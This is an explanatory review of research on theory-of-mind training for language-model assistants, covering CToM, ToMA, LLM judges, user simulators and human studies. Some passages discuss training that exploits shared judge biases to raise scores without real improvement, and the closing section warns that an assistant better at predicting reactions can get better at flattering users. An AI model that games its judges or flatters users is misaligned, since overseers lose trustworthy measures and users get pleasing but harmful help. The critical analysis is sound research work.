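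A program decides whether a predicted reply sounds satisfied only by checking it for certain words and punctuation. Its rules are based on 35,159 simulated replies about mathematics and 23,407 about writing. A question mark counts as dissatisfaction, and so do phrases such as "wrong", "still", "could you" and "instead". On the mathematics replies, the rules detected dissatisfaction in 95.6% of responses to wrong answers and 19.6% of responses to right ones. But the simulated user who gave those responses had the reference answer. When CToM is running, the rules are applied to the assistant's prediction of such a response, so their accuracy is limited by the accuracy of that prediction.

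The rules would work even less well for the friend. "I'm still smiling at your message" would trigger a revision because it contains "still", while "Thanks, that's kind" would probably pass even if the friend wrote it only to be polite. The rules also treat an empty reply as a sign of satisfaction, although people who stop replying may have given up.

In the writing task, the simulated user is instructed to name the most important thing wrong or missing in any draft, so an accurate prediction of the user's reply would usually be a complaint, however good the draft was. The content of the complaint can still help the assistant revise, but the fact that there is a complaint is only weak evidence that the draft needs revising.

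### Choosing mental states by their results

CToM predicts what the other person will say. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, September 2025) takes a different approach, called ToMAgent (ToMA). The model writes down what both speakers may be thinking, and training favours the thoughts that lead to successful conversations.

The training data come from scenarios in the style of SOTOPIA. In one, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket. One wants to share it and the other wants to keep it. Partway through the conversation, the model writes two hypotheses about the speakers' beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions or knowledge, and two possible remarks for each hypothesis. The program then simulates up to four more turns after each remark, with another model as the partner.

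Gemini Flash scores how far each character achieved their goal, from 0 to 10. The program keeps every pair of hypothesis and remark that led to an average score of at least 9 across the two characters. If none did, it keeps the best pair. The model then learns to write these hypotheses and remarks itself.

The next table gives results on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, averaged over the scores for goals, relationships and knowledge. GPT-5-mini was the judge. The middle column shows the original models, with no extra training, prompted to write down mental states before speaking.

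| Model | Original | Prompted to write mental states | ToMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.11 | 3.45 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.35 | 4.18 | 4.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.58 | 3.15 | 4.10 |

Prompting alone achieved 73% of ToMA's gain for Qwen2.5-7B and about 38% for each of the other two models. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did better than training on the successful remarks without the mental states, which scored 3.83. Most of the difference was in the relationship score, which was 2.17 with prompting and 1.36 with training on remarks alone. Writing down what a partner might feel seems to make a model more considerate, at least by the judge's scores.

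These scores also depend on the partner. In the table, each model talks to a copy of itself, so both speakers have the same training. When Hwang and colleagues paired the 7B ToMA model with untrained partners of four sizes, the two speakers' average goal score was 0.03 to 0.29 points higher than with the prompted model in its place. The difference was 0.46 points when each model talked to a copy of itself.

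ToMA doesn't check whether its hypotheses are true. It selects them by how well the conversation ends, so it can keep a wrong guess about why someone wants the blanket or discard a correct one.

### When judges both select and measure

A language model chose ToMA's training data, and another language model measured its success. If both models overrate the same habit, training makes the habit more common, which then raises the test score. Suppose that both give an extra point whenever someone proposes a compromise, whether or not it suits anyone. If training raises the share of conversations with such a proposal from 20% to 70%, the average score would rise by half a point, as much as many of the gains in the table, without any real improvement.

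Hwang and colleagues used a different company's model for the main test, which guards against errors peculiar to Gemini. They also had three more judges score the hard scenarios. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are the closest:

| Judge | Original | Prompted to write mental states | ToMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3.35 | 4.18 | 4.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.71 | 4.80 | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 1.80 | 3.10 | 3.31 |
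| Qwen3 | 3.01 | 4.16 | 4.28 |

Hwang and colleagues write that ToMA outperforms all the baselines with every judge, but by Gemini's scores prompting alone did slightly better here. If ToMA had mainly learned to score well with Gemini, we would expect the opposite. For all three models, ToMA's lead over prompting was smaller by Gemini's scores than by any other judge's. A single round of selection may not be enough to exploit one judge's quirks the way long training against a judge can.

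The four judges' scores for ToMA and the other versions correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7, but the judges could agree because they share an error, which this comparison would not reveal. ToMA succeeded largely by offering compromises, accommodating the partner and suggesting solutions, and judges may well overrate such behaviour. That could also explain the gap between GPT-4's scores and people's ratings in SOTOPIA-π.

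Human ratings of the conversations could distinguish between these explanations. Hwang and colleagues instead asked three people whether the reasoning of the judge, GPT-5-mini, was valid in 25 cases. The majority found it valid in 84% of cases for goals, 96% for knowledge and 100% for relationships. These people did not score the conversations themselves, and the sample included only five conversations by each version of the model, so it can't show whether people would prefer ToMA.

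CToM's scores avoid this circularity because they come from unit tests, which don't depend on how pleasant a reply is. However, CToM was trained and tested with the same simulated user, Qwen3-32B. It may have learned how that model responds as a user, which would help much less with a person.

### Better test scores and real conversations

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that improve theory-of-mind scores also make assistants better to talk to. They applied four methods to Llama-3.1-8B and three of them to GPT-4o. One prompt told the model to anticipate the user's needs and follow-up questions, which resembles CToM's predictions without the training. Another told it to take the user's perspective. The other two methods trained the model on stories about people's beliefs, one by imitation and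 one by reinforcement learning, which Gong and colleagues could not apply to GPT-4o.

In simulated conversations about mathematics, physics, moral questions, code and documents, no method produced a statistically significant improvement. Results were better in counselling and emotional support. The prompt to anticipate needs raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.37 to 7.58 on one set of conversations and from 7.36 to 7.54 on another. Training Llama on stories lowered its scores for ethical conduct on both sets, by up to 0.40 points.

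A hundred people then each chose a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and discussed it with the assistants for three rounds. In every round, they ranked anonymous replies from the different versions of one model, and the conversation continued from their favourite.

People showed no consistent preference. Gong and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, where 1 means everyone gave the same order and 0 means no agreement. W was 0.015 for GPT-4o (p = 0.52) and 0.004 for Llama (p = 0.94). People ranked the version of GPT-4o that anticipated needs first 29% of the time and the original first 22% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

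This is only a moderately strong test of whether theory of mind helps. The methods had raised accuracy by only 2 to 5 percentage points on one set of stories, and the perspective-taking prompt had slightly lowered it on another. If the models hardly improved at inferring what people think, we shouldn't expect users to notice. The most informative case is Llama with reinforcement learning, whose accuracy on the second set of stories rose from 61% to 81%. People ranked its replies first 11% of the time, compared with 19% for the original Llama. The training produced a large gain on stories but no visible benefit to users, and it may have made the replies worse.

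The participants also had different needs, which lowers agreement even if some people would benefit. With a hundred people divided between two models, the study could have missed a small average preference. Zeng and colleagues, who cite this work, train on the conversation itself rather than on stories, and this training may carry over better to users. But they didn't test it with people, and they call a study with human users the most important next step.

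### How simulated users differ from people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test that CToM still needs. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model after training on messages real people had written to ChatGPT. Two judges supplied the reward.

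The table shows the judges' scores out of 100 for conversations with each kind of user. The last row is for a user trained on a later collection of real messages. This user was new to every assistant.

| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the user based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Based on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
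| Based on later real messages | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points with that user but only 12 with the others. Then 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks such as blog posts and personal statements. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, so the training had no detectable benefit. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user 58.1% of the time, a modest but reliable advantage.

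The unrealistic user can't fully explain why people noticed no benefit, because the judges scored the same assistant 12 points higher even when it talked to the realistic users. Those judges also supplied the reward, so some of the 12 points may come from training that exploited their errors. The people's tasks were also narrower than the judges'.

CToM also trains with a role-playing user. Its gains in mathematics should be more reliable than the gains in this experiment, because a mathematical answer is right or wrong regardless of who asks. Its predictions of what users will say are more doubtful.

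Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how role-playing users differ from people. They used 165 customer-service tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. A total of 451 people played the customers, and so did 31 language models, all talking to the same agent. For each feature of behaviour, such as politeness or how often the customer repeats something, they calculated:

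similarity = 100 × 2 × smaller value / (simulated users' value + people's value)

If people did something in 10% of conversations and a model did it in 30%, the similarity would be 100 × 20/40 = 50. An overall index combines four groups of such features with two other measures: how closely the agent's success rate matches and how closely the customers' ratings match.

The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The largest difference was in communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45 and people scored 87. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave their information too early and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people. The models also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human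 the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

Even these people were acting out instructions, and real customers who stand to lose money may be less patient still. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers told simulated shoppers to quit if they became too annoyed, but the shoppers still behaved differently from real ones. Walking away matters especially for CToM, because its rules treat silence as satisfaction.

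Although UserLM-8B was trained on real messages, it scored only 62.0 on the index of Zhou and colleagues, well below several role-playing models. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) suggests a reason. Role-playing models generally convey more of what their task requires, while models trained on people's messages sound more natural. The paper's simulator, UserLM-2.0, is meant to do both, but real conversations still led it by 28.2% on naturalness and 8.0% on task coverage.

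A judge can't reliably measure the remaining difference either. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and the human reference conversations 0.772. The paper does not conclude that the simulated users were more human. The rubric favoured long, cooperative conversations, which simulated users tend to produce and people often don't.

### What a reply can correct

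Predicting a reply has one clear advantage over describing a state of mind, because the other person's answer can prove the prediction wrong. "The friend is upset" fits almost anything the friend might say next, but "The friend will thank me for the job listings and look at them tonight" is wrong if the friend answers "That's not what I need right now". CToM compares the prediction with the answer during training.

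*ToM-agent* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that works during the conversation. A model keeps several guesses about its partner's beliefs, desires and intentions, and rates its confidence in each. It predicts the partner's next message from the best guess and scores how similar the real message is. It then considers what the partner would have said if the guess were wrong, and uses the comparison to revise its guesses. An assistant for the friend could do the same, and lower its confidence that the friend wants practical help.

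The correction works only if the reply reveals the mistake. A friend who wanted company might answer "Thanks" to job listings out of politeness, and a friend who wanted the listings might say the same thing sincerely. The assistant would then count its prediction as correct both times.

Training also can't supply what only the user knows. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to address this by simulating users whose beliefs, goals and moods the program records. A teacher model uses these records to write replies, and a student model learns to give similar replies from the conversation alone. The student became much better at following users' preferences, but results on belief tests varied, and one of the three models tested got worse on two of those tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the records are simulator settings and don't measure any real person's mind.

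Such training can teach an assistant what people in a given situation usually want. Suppose 60% of people who write "I lost my job today" want sympathy and 40% want practical help, and nothing else in their messages distinguishes the two groups. An assistant that offers one or the other without asking which the user wants will be right at most 60% of the time, however well it models the average user.

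Even a perfect prediction of the user's reply can't show whether the assistant served the user well. If the user who wants to delete their photos wrongly believes that the cloud copies are safe, they will be delighted with clear instructions. CToM's loop would predict "Perfect, thanks", find no sign of dissatisfaction and send the instructions, and the user would lose the photos. In programming, a unit test can still fail code that a satisfied user accepted. Without such a check, an assistant that gets better at predicting people's reactions can also get better at flattering them.
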